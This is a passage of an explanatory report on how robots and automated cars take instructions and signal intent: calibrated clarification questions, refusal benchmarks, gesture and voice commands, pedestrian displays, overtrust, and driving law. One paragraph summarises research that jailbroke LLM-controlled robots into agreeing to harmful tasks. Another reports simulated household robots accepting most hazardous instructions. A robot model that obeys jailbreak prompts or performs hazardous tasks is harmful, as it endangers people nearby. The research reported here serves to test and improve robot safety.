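With *N* examples and a tolerated failure rate *ε*, the threshold is the lowest score among the best-scoring

*⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉*

right answers, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 400 examples and a failure rate of 15%, that is ⌈401 × 0.85⌉ = 341, so 341 of the 400 right answers reach the threshold. In practice Ren and colleagues set it slightly more cautiously, so that they can be 99% confident of meeting the target when they reuse the same calibration set.

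Suppose the model scores the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.41, the other options share the remaining 0.11, and the threshold is 0.30. Both bowls pass, so the robot asks which one to use. With a threshold of 0.45, only the plastic bowl would pass, and the robot would act without asking. If a user tolerates fewer failures, the threshold is lower, so more options pass and the robot asks more questions.

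If each step of a five-step task has an independent 85% chance of being right, the whole task has only a 44% chance (0.85⁵). Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences, giving each one the lowest score that any of its correct steps received, so that the target applies to the whole task.

They tested the method on real robots against a simpler one that treats the model's scores as accurate. They tuned the simpler method to produce correct plans at the same rate.

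| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, 75% | Conformal prediction | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Scores at face value | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen errands, 85% | Conformal prediction | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Scores at face value | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

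Asking questions made a large difference, but the robot had to ask many of them. Many of the test instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen might ask less often. An owner who is asked a question on nearly every job may start answering without thinking.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the robot's choice of action, not its execution. In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model lists every relevant object. If the camera misses the metal bowl, the robot detects no ambiguity and doesn't ask. Finally, it assumes that the person answers correctly, which is a strong assumption when they are calling out from another room.

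New situations must also resemble the calibration set. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen has no guarantee in a home with toddlers.

The guaranteed success rate is an average over all situations. If 3% of instructions could start a fire, a robot could get every one of them wrong and still meet a target of 85%. A user could set a stricter target for dangerous tasks, but somebody would first have to identify them and collect enough examples. Conformal prediction also can't catch every confident mistake. For example, if the model gives the metal bowl a confidence score of 0.95, the robot puts it in the microwave without asking the user.

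The guarantee holds even for a poor model. When the researchers substituted GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two options regardless of their content, the system still met its target for correct plans but needed help 86% of the time. A better model mainly reduces the number of questions. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues pursued this in *Introspective Planning* (2024) by having the model reason from similar past cases before the same kind of calibration. They reported fewer unnecessary questions.

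### Testing whether robots refuse

A clear instruction from the owner can still be dangerous. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) uses the ASIMOV benchmark to test whether AI models notice. Each model is given a situation, sometimes with a picture, and an instruction, and is asked whether the instruction is desirable. Its answers are then compared with people's judgements. Some models also receive a "constitution", a written list of rules for the robot's behaviour. The best combination of model and constitution, which used rules generated by an AI model, agreed with people 84.3% of the time.

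Asimov's Three Laws are among the best-known candidates for a robot constitution. The Second Law requires a robot to obey people unless doing so would harm someone, but it does not distinguish a homeowner from a burglar.

The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, focuses on physical danger. In *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues ask whether models understand that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand a child a hot cup of coffee. According to the paper on this version, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), the scenarios draw on a source of about 500,000 injury reports a year, so they include accidents that a programmer might never think of. The benchmark also tests whether a model obeys explicit physical limits, which is closer to how a factory would instruct a robot.

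Robots can judge an instruction more easily than they can refuse one in the middle of a job. In *SafeAgentBench* (2024), Sheng Yin and colleagues gave simulated household robots 750 tasks, many of them hazardous. Even the most cautious system refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. These systems are now dated, but the result shows that a robot can plan well and still accept most hazardous instructions.

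Refusal isn't always the best response. A robot told to carry a pan of hot oil past a child could wait, take another route or ask the child to move. For this reason, Cui, Zhao and colleagues criticise tests that accept only a yes or a no (*EmbodiSafety*, 2026). Their own test has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that unfold over time. It scores whether a model both understands the hazard and chooses a safe response.

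The newest ASIMOV test, ASIMOV-Agentic, evaluates the planning model that sends instructions to a robot's movement model. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and requests human help when uncertain, according to Google DeepMind (2026). Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Google built both the model and the tests, so independent results would be more convincing.

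A language model that refuses a harmful request may still accept it when it is worded to get around the model's rules. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Alexander Robey and colleagues used automatically generated prompts to get three robotic systems, including a commercial robot dog, to agree to harmful tasks. In many of their tests, every attempt succeeded. Such attacks are another reason to check who is speaking and to keep physical limits outside the language model.

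### Hand signals on the road

On the road, a gesture can overrule a traffic light. To read a gesture, a car first has to find the person making it. It then usually estimates the positions of the shoulders, elbows and wrists and follows them for a second or two. The car needs more than one frame because an arm beckoning it forward and an arm signalling it to stop may pass through the same position.

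Jian He and colleagues (2020) trained a system to recognise the eight standard gestures of Chinese traffic police. It scored about 91% on a measure that penalises missed, extra and mistaken gestures. If a car had an independent 91% chance of recognising each gesture, it would get ten in a row right about 39% of the time. Recognising a fixed set of gestures on video is also easier than interpreting an officer on the street, who may improvise, hold a torch or be signalling to the driver behind.

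In 2019, Waymo released a video of its car following an officer's hand signals at a junction where the traffic lights had failed. One successful demonstration doesn't show how often the car fails to follow such signals, and robotaxi companies do not appear to publish that figure. Known failures include the cars that NHTSA found had failed to respond to flares and flashing lights, and the Waymo that tried to pass patrol cars on Interstate 280. These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate without the total number of such encounters.

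A cyclist's hand signal announces a plan rather than giving an order. The car should predict a turn and leave room, but the cyclist may change her mind. She will probably put her hand back on the handlebar before she turns, so the software has to remember the signal. Google said in 2016 that its cars did this. The meaning of a hand signal also varies by country. In the United States, a left arm bent upwards signals a right turn, and a car trained elsewhere could mistake it for a wave.

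Road workers often combine gestures with a sign that reads "stop" on one side and "slow" on the other. The sign is easier to recognise than a hand. The worker's authority normally extends only to the roadworks. Since anyone can buy an orange vest, a car also needs to consider the surroundings to judge whether someone is directing traffic. A man in a vest near a row of cones and a lorry with flashing lights probably is. If he stands alone on an empty street at night, the safest response may be to stop and let a remote assistant look.

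### The UN's draft guidance on road safety agents

In April 2026 the UK proposed guidance on "road safety agents" for the UN rules on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under the proposal, an automated driving system should have ways to detect and respond to these agents' instructions. An agent might tell the car to pull over, give way, stay where it is after a collision, move out of the way, avoid a particular road or not overtake.

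These instructions may come by lights, siren, audio message, written sign or a message on a police car's light bar. Surprisingly, GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal leaves hand signals off this list, though they may be the only way an officer on foot can give instructions.

The proposal gives manufacturers considerable freedom. The system may hand the driving to a fallback user, if the car has one. A manufacturer may also rely on remote intervention or let the agent drive the car. This flexibility is practical because nobody can yet guarantee that a car will recognize every officer's instructions. A car that can't recognize a raised palm could still connect the officer to a person who can help.

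Both alternatives, phoning the company and getting in to drive, take time. During the San Francisco power cut, one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the phone to Waymo. An officer who gets in to drive has to leave what she was doing. The car must also unlock for her and have a steering wheel, which Zoox's robotaxis lack. It has to verify that she is an officer, or a thief could use the same procedure.

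The guidance explains the UN rules and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, adds no new obligations. Some governments wanted to finish it early, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations. The UN vehicle forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in the United States, NHTSA is considering chapters on emergency responders and roadworks for its own voluntary guidance and plans to accept comments until July 2027.

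### Why a shouted "stop" is not enough

A spoken command is useful when someone's hands are full or the button is across the room, but a safety stop can't depend on speech alone.

Noise is the most obvious reason spoken commands can fail. Ordinary speech reaches about 60 decibels at one metre, while a loud factory exceeds 85. A person who is choking or trapped may not be able to shout.

Speech software also works less well for some people than for others. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' systems on recordings of American speakers. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Recognition has improved since, and a single word such as "stop" is easier to recognize than a conversation, but a safety device has to work for everyone who might stand near the machine.

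Spoken commands also add delay. If it takes 0.4 seconds to say "stop" and software takes another 0.6 seconds to transcribe the word and send a new command, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels a metre before it begins to slow down.

Finally, the machine may obey the wrong voice. A recording, a television or a cloned voice could stop a robot or, more dangerously, make it resume while someone is reaching inside. In 2017, researchers at Zhejiang University in China controlled voice assistants with ultrasound, which people cannot hear.

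A camera that stops a robot when people approach can be unreliable too. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume work once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that its models' ability to stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

Manufacturers can make spoken stop commands more useful by making a robot easier to stop than to restart. A slow household robot, for example, could halt for any voice or sudden scream and resume only when its owner presses a button.

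## How machines show people what they will do

People often do not need to stop or instruct a machine if they can tell early what it is about to do. Machines show this through both implicit and explicit signals.

### Implicit and explicit signals

An implicit signal is part of a movement that the machine makes anyway, while an explicit signal serves only to communicate. Suppose Ana is waiting to cross a street as a robotaxi approaches. If it slows early and stops well short of her, its movement is an implicit signal that it is giving way. It could also give an explicit signal by lighting a lamp, showing the word "Walk", projecting a path onto the road, playing a tone or speaking. A vehicle's explicit signals to people outside it make up its external display.

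Robots also use both implicit and explicit signals. A robot signals implicitly when it keeps its distance or turns its body towards a doorway before moving off. Its gaze can be either kind of signal. A robot that has to turn its head to point its camera shows onlookers where the camera is looking, but cartoon eyes on a screen can point anywhere.

A car can light a lamp to signal that it is giving way and still keep going, so an explicit signal can be false in a way that braking can't. But braking is often ambiguous. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) points out that a car that slows down might be giving way, approaching cautiously or uncertain what to do.

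### Legible and predictable motion

A machine's motion is predictable if it matches what an onlooker who knows the machine's goal would expect, and legible if an onlooker who does not know the goal can infer it early and correctly. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that these properties can conflict. A robot arm's motion is predictable if it moves straight toward a cup, but if another cup stands beside it, an onlooker may not know which one the robot is reaching for until its hand is almost there.

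Their model assumes that onlookers expect a robot to move efficiently. If the hand started at *S* and has now reached *Q*, an onlooker should believe in each possible goal *G* in proportion to

*P(G) × exp[−(C + V(Q, G) − V(S, G))]*

*P(G)* is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, *C* is the cost of the movement so far, and *V* is the lowest possible cost of getting from a point to the goal. The inner bracket is the extra cost of the robot's detour so far if *G* is its goal. A larger detour makes the goal less likely. Dividing each result by the total makes the beliefs add up to 1.

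Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, and both are equally likely targets at first. For simplicity, let each 2 cm of path carry a penalty of one unit. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup. After moving 10 cm forward, its hand is 2.5 cm right of centre on a direct path, or 8 cm right of centre if it exaggerates its movement to the right.

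| Path | Detour if it wants the right cup | Detour if it wants the left cup | Belief in the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 cm | 1.6 cm | 69% |
| Exaggerated | 1.6 cm | 6.6 cm | 92% |

For the direct path, the onlooker's belief in the true goal is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.79), or about 0.69. The exaggerated path makes the whole reach only 4% longer if the hand then goes straight to the cup. To score a complete movement, the researchers average this belief over time, giving early moments more weight.

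In a test of the idea, more than 400 people recruited online watched videos of a dot, a robot and a person reaching for one of two objects. Those who saw the exaggerated movements generally identified the goal sooner, while the direct movements were closer to what people expected when they knew the goal.

Exaggerating a robot's movement makes its intention clearer only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far the robot could depart from the expected path. Within this limit, more exaggeration made the movement more legible. Beyond it, people found the movement confusing and became less confident that they knew the robot's intention. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested legible and predictable movement in a physical task that people shared with a robot. Both kinds of movement improved performance and made people more comfortable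 with the robot.

Other researchers have questioned whether curved, exaggerated movements are best. In one comparison, straight movements conveyed the goal better than curved ones. In another, simple or straight movements could work just as well, depending on how human the robot looked.

A mobile robot can make its path legible by veering early to the side on which it plans to pass. Christoforos Mavrogiannis and colleagues tested software designed to do this with 105 people who walked around a robot in a crowded laboratory space (*Effects of Distinct Robot Navigation Strategies on Human Behavior in a Crowded Environment*, 2019). People took smoother paths around this robot than around one that a person steered remotely. Their opinions of the robots did not detectably differ, so asking people what they think of a robot may miss an effect on how they walk. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes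 an experiment with a large sweeping robot and a smaller cleaning robot, in which both the robots' size and their movement affected how people moved around them.

Robots can also project arrows onto the floor. In *Hey Robot, Which Way Are You Going?* (2021), Nicholas Hetherington and colleagues showed videos of a mobile robot to more than 200 people online. Participants usually found projected arrows more acceptable than flashing lights, and did not find it acceptable for the robot to give no signal. But they only watched videos, so they could not bump into the robot if they misread it.

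### How people and drivers negotiate a crossing

Inventors of external displays often assume that pedestrians rely on a driver's nod, wave or glance, which a driverless car can't give. To test this, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, used observers' records of 701 encounters in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approached the same space at about the same time. The encounters took place at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich. None of the sites had traffic lights at the crossing point, and drivers had priority at all but one.

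No driver honked, and only two flashed their headlights. About 4% of the drivers whose hands the observers could see made a gesture. Around 6% of pedestrians made one, and 89% looked towards the approaching vehicle. The team had planned to record eye contact but dropped it after a pilot study because observers could not be certain when it happened.

Pedestrians gave similar answers when the researchers questioned them after crossing. They said they relied more on the vehicle's speed, distance and braking than on the driver, and only 27% said they had used eye contact to show they wanted to cross. About half of those questioned in Leeds and Athens had used no information from the driver. An earlier video study, *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, also found that eye contact played no major role and that the vehicle's motion mattered more.

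This is strong evidence that most crossings do not need an explicit signal, but signals may matter in the few cases where people use them. In a city with a million such encounters a day, a 4% rate would mean 40,000 gestures. Lee and colleagues avoided rush hour and chose roads with limits of around 50 km/h. They expect more explicit communication on slower streets and in deadlocks, when everyone is waiting for someone else to go.

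### Trials with a hidden driver

*Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) studied how pedestrians react to a car with no visible driver. A driver disguised as a car seat looked out through sheer black fabric and held the bottom of the steering wheel. The car had imitation sensors and the words "Stanford Autonomous Car" on it, but no external display. He drove it up to a crossing and around a traffic circle on Stanford's campus in California.

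Cameras recorded 67 people encountering the car. Of the 30 interviewed, 26 thought it was driving itself. Only two of the 67 clearly avoided walking in front of it. Both did so on a day when the hidden driver deliberately drove more aggressively and sometimes moved forward again after stopping. Other people hesitated when this happened, and some looked for a driver. The empty seat was a problem mainly when the car moved in confusing ways.

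The campus was full of people used to new technology, and the experiment did not include an ordinary car for comparison. In *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, Li, Currano and colleagues used the method to observe 130 people in the Netherlands. Pedestrians there did change their behaviour around the car with the hidden driver. Groups looked at it for longer than lone pedestrians did, but spent less time looking at an ordinary car.

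In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) added displays to a similar car on a campus in Nottingham, England. One showed a face with eyes, another a simple picture of a car, and a third an abstract light pattern above the windscreen. On some runs, the car had no display. The researchers filmed 520 pedestrians, and only four crossed behind the car instead of in front of it.

The face attracted the most attention. People looked at the car for an average of 2.9 seconds when it showed the face and 1.9 seconds when it had no display. They also took longer to cross, 8.5 seconds compared with 7.6. Some stopped to take photographs, so the face may have entertained people more than it helped them.

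A survey of 64 people suggests the same. Of the 43 who had been waiting to cross, only 17 had noticed the display before deciding to go, and 10 said it had influenced them. Most respondents found the face and the car picture clear, but 15 of the 18 who had seen the abstract pattern found it unclear. Even so, many wanted future driverless cars to give explicit signals. About one in eight of the filmed pedestrians gestured to the car, usually to thank the driver they could not see.

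### Why real robotaxis may be harder to read

A hidden human decides when to brake and how smoothly to pull away in these trials, so they test the effect of an empty seat, not of software that drives differently from a person. *The Halting Problem* (2023), by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, examined publicly posted videos of Waymo cars and of Teslas using Full Self-Driving. Both kinds of car sometimes failed to give way, and sometimes failed to go when another road user gave way to them. A car that hesitates after someone has waved it through gives that person a confusing implicit signal, whatever the reason for the delay.

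Crash records measure safety more directly. In a 2025 study, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles and estimated that the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo was assessing its own product. The figure also reflects everything the cars do to avoid people, so it can't show whether pedestrians understood the cars, since a cautious car can avoid someone who has misread it.

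### What external displays add

A display can give a pedestrian information before the car's movement makes it obvious. If a car at 50 km/h brakes evenly over 50 metres, it takes

*2 × 50 ÷ 13.9 ≈ 7.2 seconds*

to stop. Ana will probably want to start crossing before then, and in the first second of braking the car loses only about 7 km/h, which is hard to judge from the front. A lamp that lights when braking begins could save her several seconds of waiting.

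Colley and colleagues tested a lamp of this kind in virtual reality. Each of their 40 participants played a pedestrian, a cyclist and a driver. The automated car had a band of cyan light around all four sides, which pulsed when the car was giving way. With the light, participants felt safer, trusted the car more and found the encounters less mentally demanding. This held for all three roles and when other people were standing nearby or crossing the participant's path, so one design may be enough for everyone who can see it.

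The researchers tested only encounters in which the automated car gave way, because a slowing car is ambiguous and a display should be most useful then. The light was therefore always right, so the experiment can't show what happens when people trust a light that is wrong.

### When the display is wrong

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2022), Anees Ahamed Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested how pedestrians respond when a car's display misleads them. Sixty people each faced 50 approaching cars in a room with a street projected onto its walls. The display normally came on only when the car was giving way, but twice it came on and the car kept going. The first time, about a third of the participants stepped into the road.

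Pedestrians face the same problem of calibrated trust as drivers, but with less protection. A reliable display gives people a good reason to stop checking the car's speed, so they are not watching for a rare fault when it happens. Engineers could reduce the danger by making the light depend on measured braking rather than on the software's plan to brake, but the light would then come on slightly later and save less time.

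A display that is right about its own car can also endanger a pedestrian. Suppose the robotaxi in the near lane stops and shows Ana the word "Walk". She steps out, but a van in the next lane has not stopped. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should not wave pedestrians across. Most researchers likewise favour displays that describe what the car is doing and let the pedestrian decide whether to cross, according to Large and colleagues.

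*Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of message on a virtual four-lane street. The 45 participants, aged 20 to 28, wore eye-tracking headsets. Some cars displayed instructions such as "Walk" or "Stop", others displayed their own state, such as "Braking" or "Driving", and others displayed nothing. The displays increased mental effort and distraction. They misled participants mainly when the car giving way was in a different lane from the one the participant had to deal with.

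In that situation, the instructions caused more misjudgements than the descriptions, but people looked at the descriptions for longer and found them more demanding. That is understandable, since Ana has to work out what "Braking" means for her. Most participants studied or worked in transport, so the general public might find the displays even harder.

### Several readers, and people who cannot see

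A driver can look at one person and wave, but a display is visible to everyone in front of it. If a robotaxi shows "Walk" to a pedestrian, a cyclist about to pass between the car and the pedestrian may think the message is for him, and so may a child on the far pavement. A description such as "Stopped" is safer because it is true for everyone, although people can't tell from it whether the car has detected them.

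A car could display a message only when someone seems to need it. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) tested a system that monitors how well car and pedestrian are coordinating and decides when to show a message. The system improved the encounter for some pedestrians but may also have distracted them. It has to infer what each person intends, so if it causes a misunderstanding by misreading the scene, the same error could affect the message meant to resolve it.

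None of these visual messages helps a blind pedestrian. Colley and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with impaired vision preferred clear speech to other signals. But if three robotaxis stop at a junction and each announces that it is waiting, a blind listener has to work out which voice belongs to which car, perhaps over the noise of a bus. Text also excludes young children and people who cannot read the local language, which is one reason to use a plain light instead.

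### Turquoise marker lamps

A marker lamp shows that an automated driving system is in control, but not what the car will do next. SAE International recommends blue-green for these lamps, a colour that other drivers should not confuse with brake lights, indicators or police lights. The lamps could help a police officer understand why a person in the driver's seat is reading, and prompt other drivers to expect the car to drive cautiously.

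In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz announced that it had permission to use turquoise lamps with its Level 3 system on test cars in California and, from the 2026 model year, on cars for sale in Nevada. German authorities later allowed the lamps on test cars too. Mercedes has dropped the Level 3 system from its latest model update, so few cars on the road may end up with the lamps.

A marker lamp could be worse than no lamp if a pedestrian misreads it. Mercedes chose turquoise to show that the car is driving itself, while Colley and colleagues used cyan, a very similar colour, to show that it is giving way. A pedestrian who has learned that the colour means "giving way" could step in front of a car that uses it to mean "self-driving". Regulators would therefore need to agree on both the colour and its meaning. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN's expert group has listed external displays among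 the topics missing from its first rules for automated driving.

### Following a robot through smoke

People may follow a robot's signals even when they have seen it make mistakes. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues asked 26 people to follow a robot to a meeting room at Georgia Tech. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It led half of them straight there, but first took the other half into the wrong room and went round in circles.

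Each participant then closed the door and began a questionnaire. The researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When participants came out, the robot was lit up and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave the way they had come in. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it get lost.

Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor (*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*) that the team had expected only some participants to trust the robot. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in.

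The result is striking, but it does not support the newspaper's headline, because no human guide took part. As many participants might have followed an illuminated arrow on the wall. Participants also knew they were in a university study and may have trusted the researchers to provide a safe robot. In the main experiment, following the robot did lead to an exit.

In the researchers' earlier studies of computer-simulated emergencies, by contrast, people became less willing to follow a robot after seeing it make a mistake. People may behave differently when they can smell smoke and have seconds to decide, but the simulated and physical studies also differed in other ways, so comparing them does not establish why the results differed.

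Later studies have mostly tested related behaviour instead of repeating the fire experiment. In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Serena Booth and colleagues had a robot ask people to let it into a locked student residence at Harvard. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone let it in, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When the robot appeared to be delivering food, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in. Whether people obey a robot therefore seems to depend heavily on whether they are alone and whether the robot has a believable purpose.

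Alan Wagner, one of the researchers behind the fire experiment, has continued this work at Pennsylvania State University. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020), a paper from the university, notes that people in emergencies tend to form calm crowds and follow them, so a robot that misdirects one person could misdirect many. Wagner's *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024) still concludes that people tend to overtrust robots. This adds to the evidence but is not an independent replication.

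Robinette and colleagues concluded that a robot in a dangerous setting must either work perfectly or clearly show when it is malfunctioning. No robot works perfectly, so it must be able to show doubt. Passers-by seem to respond when it does. *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025) reports that people stepped in 29 times to help a robot that displayed its uncertainty during 15.5 hours on the street. A fault the robot has not detected is harder to deal with, because the robot will keep pointing the wrong way without showing any doubt.

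### Are displays worth having?

Supporters of external displays cite experiments in which people felt safer and found crossing easier. Sceptics reply that pedestrians already manage by watching how vehicles move, and that a car that brakes early and smoothly does not need a display. The sceptics have the better evidence for an ordinary crossing. Their case is weaker when a car is standing still, because Ana cannot tell from its motion whether it is waiting for her, letting out a passenger or about to pull away. The Stanford pedestrians hesitated when a stopped car started again, so a clear warning that the car is about to move may be more useful than an invitation to cross.

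A third group objects that displays move work from the company to the pedestrian. Ana has to notice the message, understand it and perhaps learn different symbols for each company's cars. If she is hit, the company might argue that she ignored a warning. This objection is persuasive against any car that needs pedestrians to obey its display in order to avoid hitting them, but it is much weaker if the car would be just as safe for someone who never looked at the display.

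A delivery robot might ask pedestrians to move, as in the title of *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a paper on studying robots by walking alongside them. The request is clear and polite, and most pedestrians could easily step aside. But someone in a wheelchair on a narrow pavement may have nowhere to go, so the robot has to be able to back up.

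## What the law requires of vehicles

Traffic law developed assuming that every moving car has a human driver. When software drives, the law must specify who counts as the driver, what a company must prove before its cars use public roads, and which human must be reachable while the cars are on the road.

Suppose a driverless taxi reaches a junction where a police officer on foot is turning traffic away from a fire. The car does not recognise her raised palm, drives past her and stops in front of a fire engine. It requests help from a remote assistant, who is busy with other cars and answers four minutes later. Nobody is hurt. The software failed to respond to the officer, and the company had too few staff to correct the mistake quickly. Depending on the country, one company may be legally responsible for both failures, or two companies and a named employee may share the responsibility.

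### Who counts as the driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment that took effect in July 2022 lets an automated driving system meet this requirement if it complies with the technical rules and with the law of the country where it operates. Each country can therefore decide who takes on the driver's legal duties.

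A driver using driver assistance remains responsible throughout, but Germany and Britain treat Level 3 in nearly opposite ways. Under a German law of 2017, a person who switches on a Level 3 system is still the driver. She may turn away from the road, but she must stay alert enough to take over when the system prompts her or when she ought to notice that something is plainly wrong. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a role, the user-in-charge, for someone who sits at the controls while the vehicle drives itself. She is immune from prosecution for the way an authorised vehicle drives, so if it speeds while she is reading, she commits no speeding offence. The regulator deals instead with the company that vouched for the car, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity.

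After a takeover request, Ana keeps her immunity only until the time allowed for responding runs out. She then has a driver's liabilities even if she has not touched the wheel. She must also stay fit to drive throughout the trip, and she remains responsible for things like insurance. Under the British rule she can wait for a clear signal, whereas a German court may decide afterwards that she should have noticed a fault without one. Takeover experiments suggest that people absorbed in a book are poor at noticing such faults, so the British rule fits human ability better.

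If nobody on board can take over, Britain will require a licensed operator to oversee the trip, in addition to the authorised company. Germany requires the vehicle's registered keeper to appoint a technical supervisor. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator when police assess traffic offences. A 2022 regulation in the Chinese city of Shenzhen holds the owner or manager of a car without a driver responsible for its violations. None of these laws treats a robotaxi passenger as the driver.

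Britain's system is not yet fully in operation. In July, Gardner (2026) wrote in *UN automated driving regulation* that the Act still needed secondary legislation and guidance on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring. The government aims to finish this work in the second half of 2027, and to allow small passenger pilots under separate permits before then.

### What a company must prove first

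In Europe and Japan, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first worldwide rules for approving automated driving systems as two parallel texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The general standard requires the system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's guide to the draft that experts approved in January, lists some more specific requirements. The system must not cause a collision, must detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and must try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The draft also required cars to remain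 stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directed otherwise.

These requirements contain few numerical limits. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the UN forum in March that the rules rely less on strict pass-fail tests than on a company's own safety work and its later monitoring. That work has five main parts.

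| Duty | What the manufacturer must do | What it could mean for the car at the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run audited processes for finding and controlling risks, from development until the cars leave service | Somebody has the job of asking what the car will do when an officer on foot signals to it |
| Credible testing | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the simulator's results deserve trust | Simulated officers have to gesture as varied real ones do |
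| Safety case | Present claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | The company claims that its cars obey officers, explains why and supplies the test results |
| Monitoring and reporting | Track the cars in use, investigate dangerous events and report them | The company looks for other cars that have driven past officers |
| Data recording | Store safety-related data in a standard format and protect it from tampering | Investigators can establish that the system was driving |

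This scheme centres on the safety case. For example, the company might claim that its taxis respond safely to officers directing traffic because the car recognises common gestures and, when uncertain, stops and contacts a remote assistant. The company would need evidence of how well the car recognises gestures, how often it fails to detect its own uncertainty, and how quickly assistants respond when many cars request help at once. An authority that reviewed this case before the San Francisco power cut could have asked for the evidence on response times, though the rules do not guarantee that it would have.

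An audited safety management system would probably have helped in Tempe, where Uber's test unit had no formal safety plan. A test of the car's braking alone would not have revealed that the plan was missing.

Monitoring depends on which events companies must report. In the January draft, the triggers for a report included injuries that needed medical attention and damage that led to a tow. The taxi that blocked a fire engine for four minutes would meet neither trigger, though companies must also report periodically on wider trends. Delaying an emergency crew can lead to a death elsewhere, which a threshold based on the car's own collisions would not cover.

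### The competent and careful driver

A manufacturer has to explain how it compares its car with a human driver. Proposed guidance allows several methods without recommending one over the others, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. A manufacturer may compare its car with a reference driver, or check whether the car behaves as a careful driver would.

Suppose a company's reference driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h she needs

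*13.9 × 0.75 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 24 metres*

to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, she avoids him, so the automated car must avoid him too. If he steps out 15 metres ahead, she has under 5 metres left for braking and hits him at about 41 km/h. A car that hit him at 41 km/h would then match the benchmark. The result depends heavily on the reaction time that the company picks, and the calculation leaves out the careful driver's habit of slowing down beforehand near a parked bus that might hide somebody. A check on behaviour covers that habit but is harder to turn into a number. For an officer's raised palm, neither method supplies an obvious pass mark.

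American consumer and industry groups both criticised the benchmark when NHTSA asked for comments. Consumer Reports (2026) accepted the comparison as a general concept but considered it insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, also wanted measurable criteria, and quoted NHTSA's 2025 admission that the data and methods for such standards did not yet exist. The Alliance would rather rely on the absence of unreasonable risk for now, but "unreasonable" is no easier to measure than "careful".

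The Alliance also objected to the absolute requirement that a car must not cause collisions, because sensors have limits and other road users are unpredictable. The Alliance is right that no driver can promise this. It also pointed out that help may take a long time to reach a car that has to stay put after a crash in parts of the United States. That is a reason to let a qualified remote worker release the car after checking the scene, but a weak reason to let the car decide alone, since Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian when it did so.

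A safety case is harder to write for software that learns the whole driving task in one model. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan told the UN group in October that such systems offer limited insight into their decisions and make the cause of a crash harder to find. The group has not yet decided whether these systems need separate requirements.

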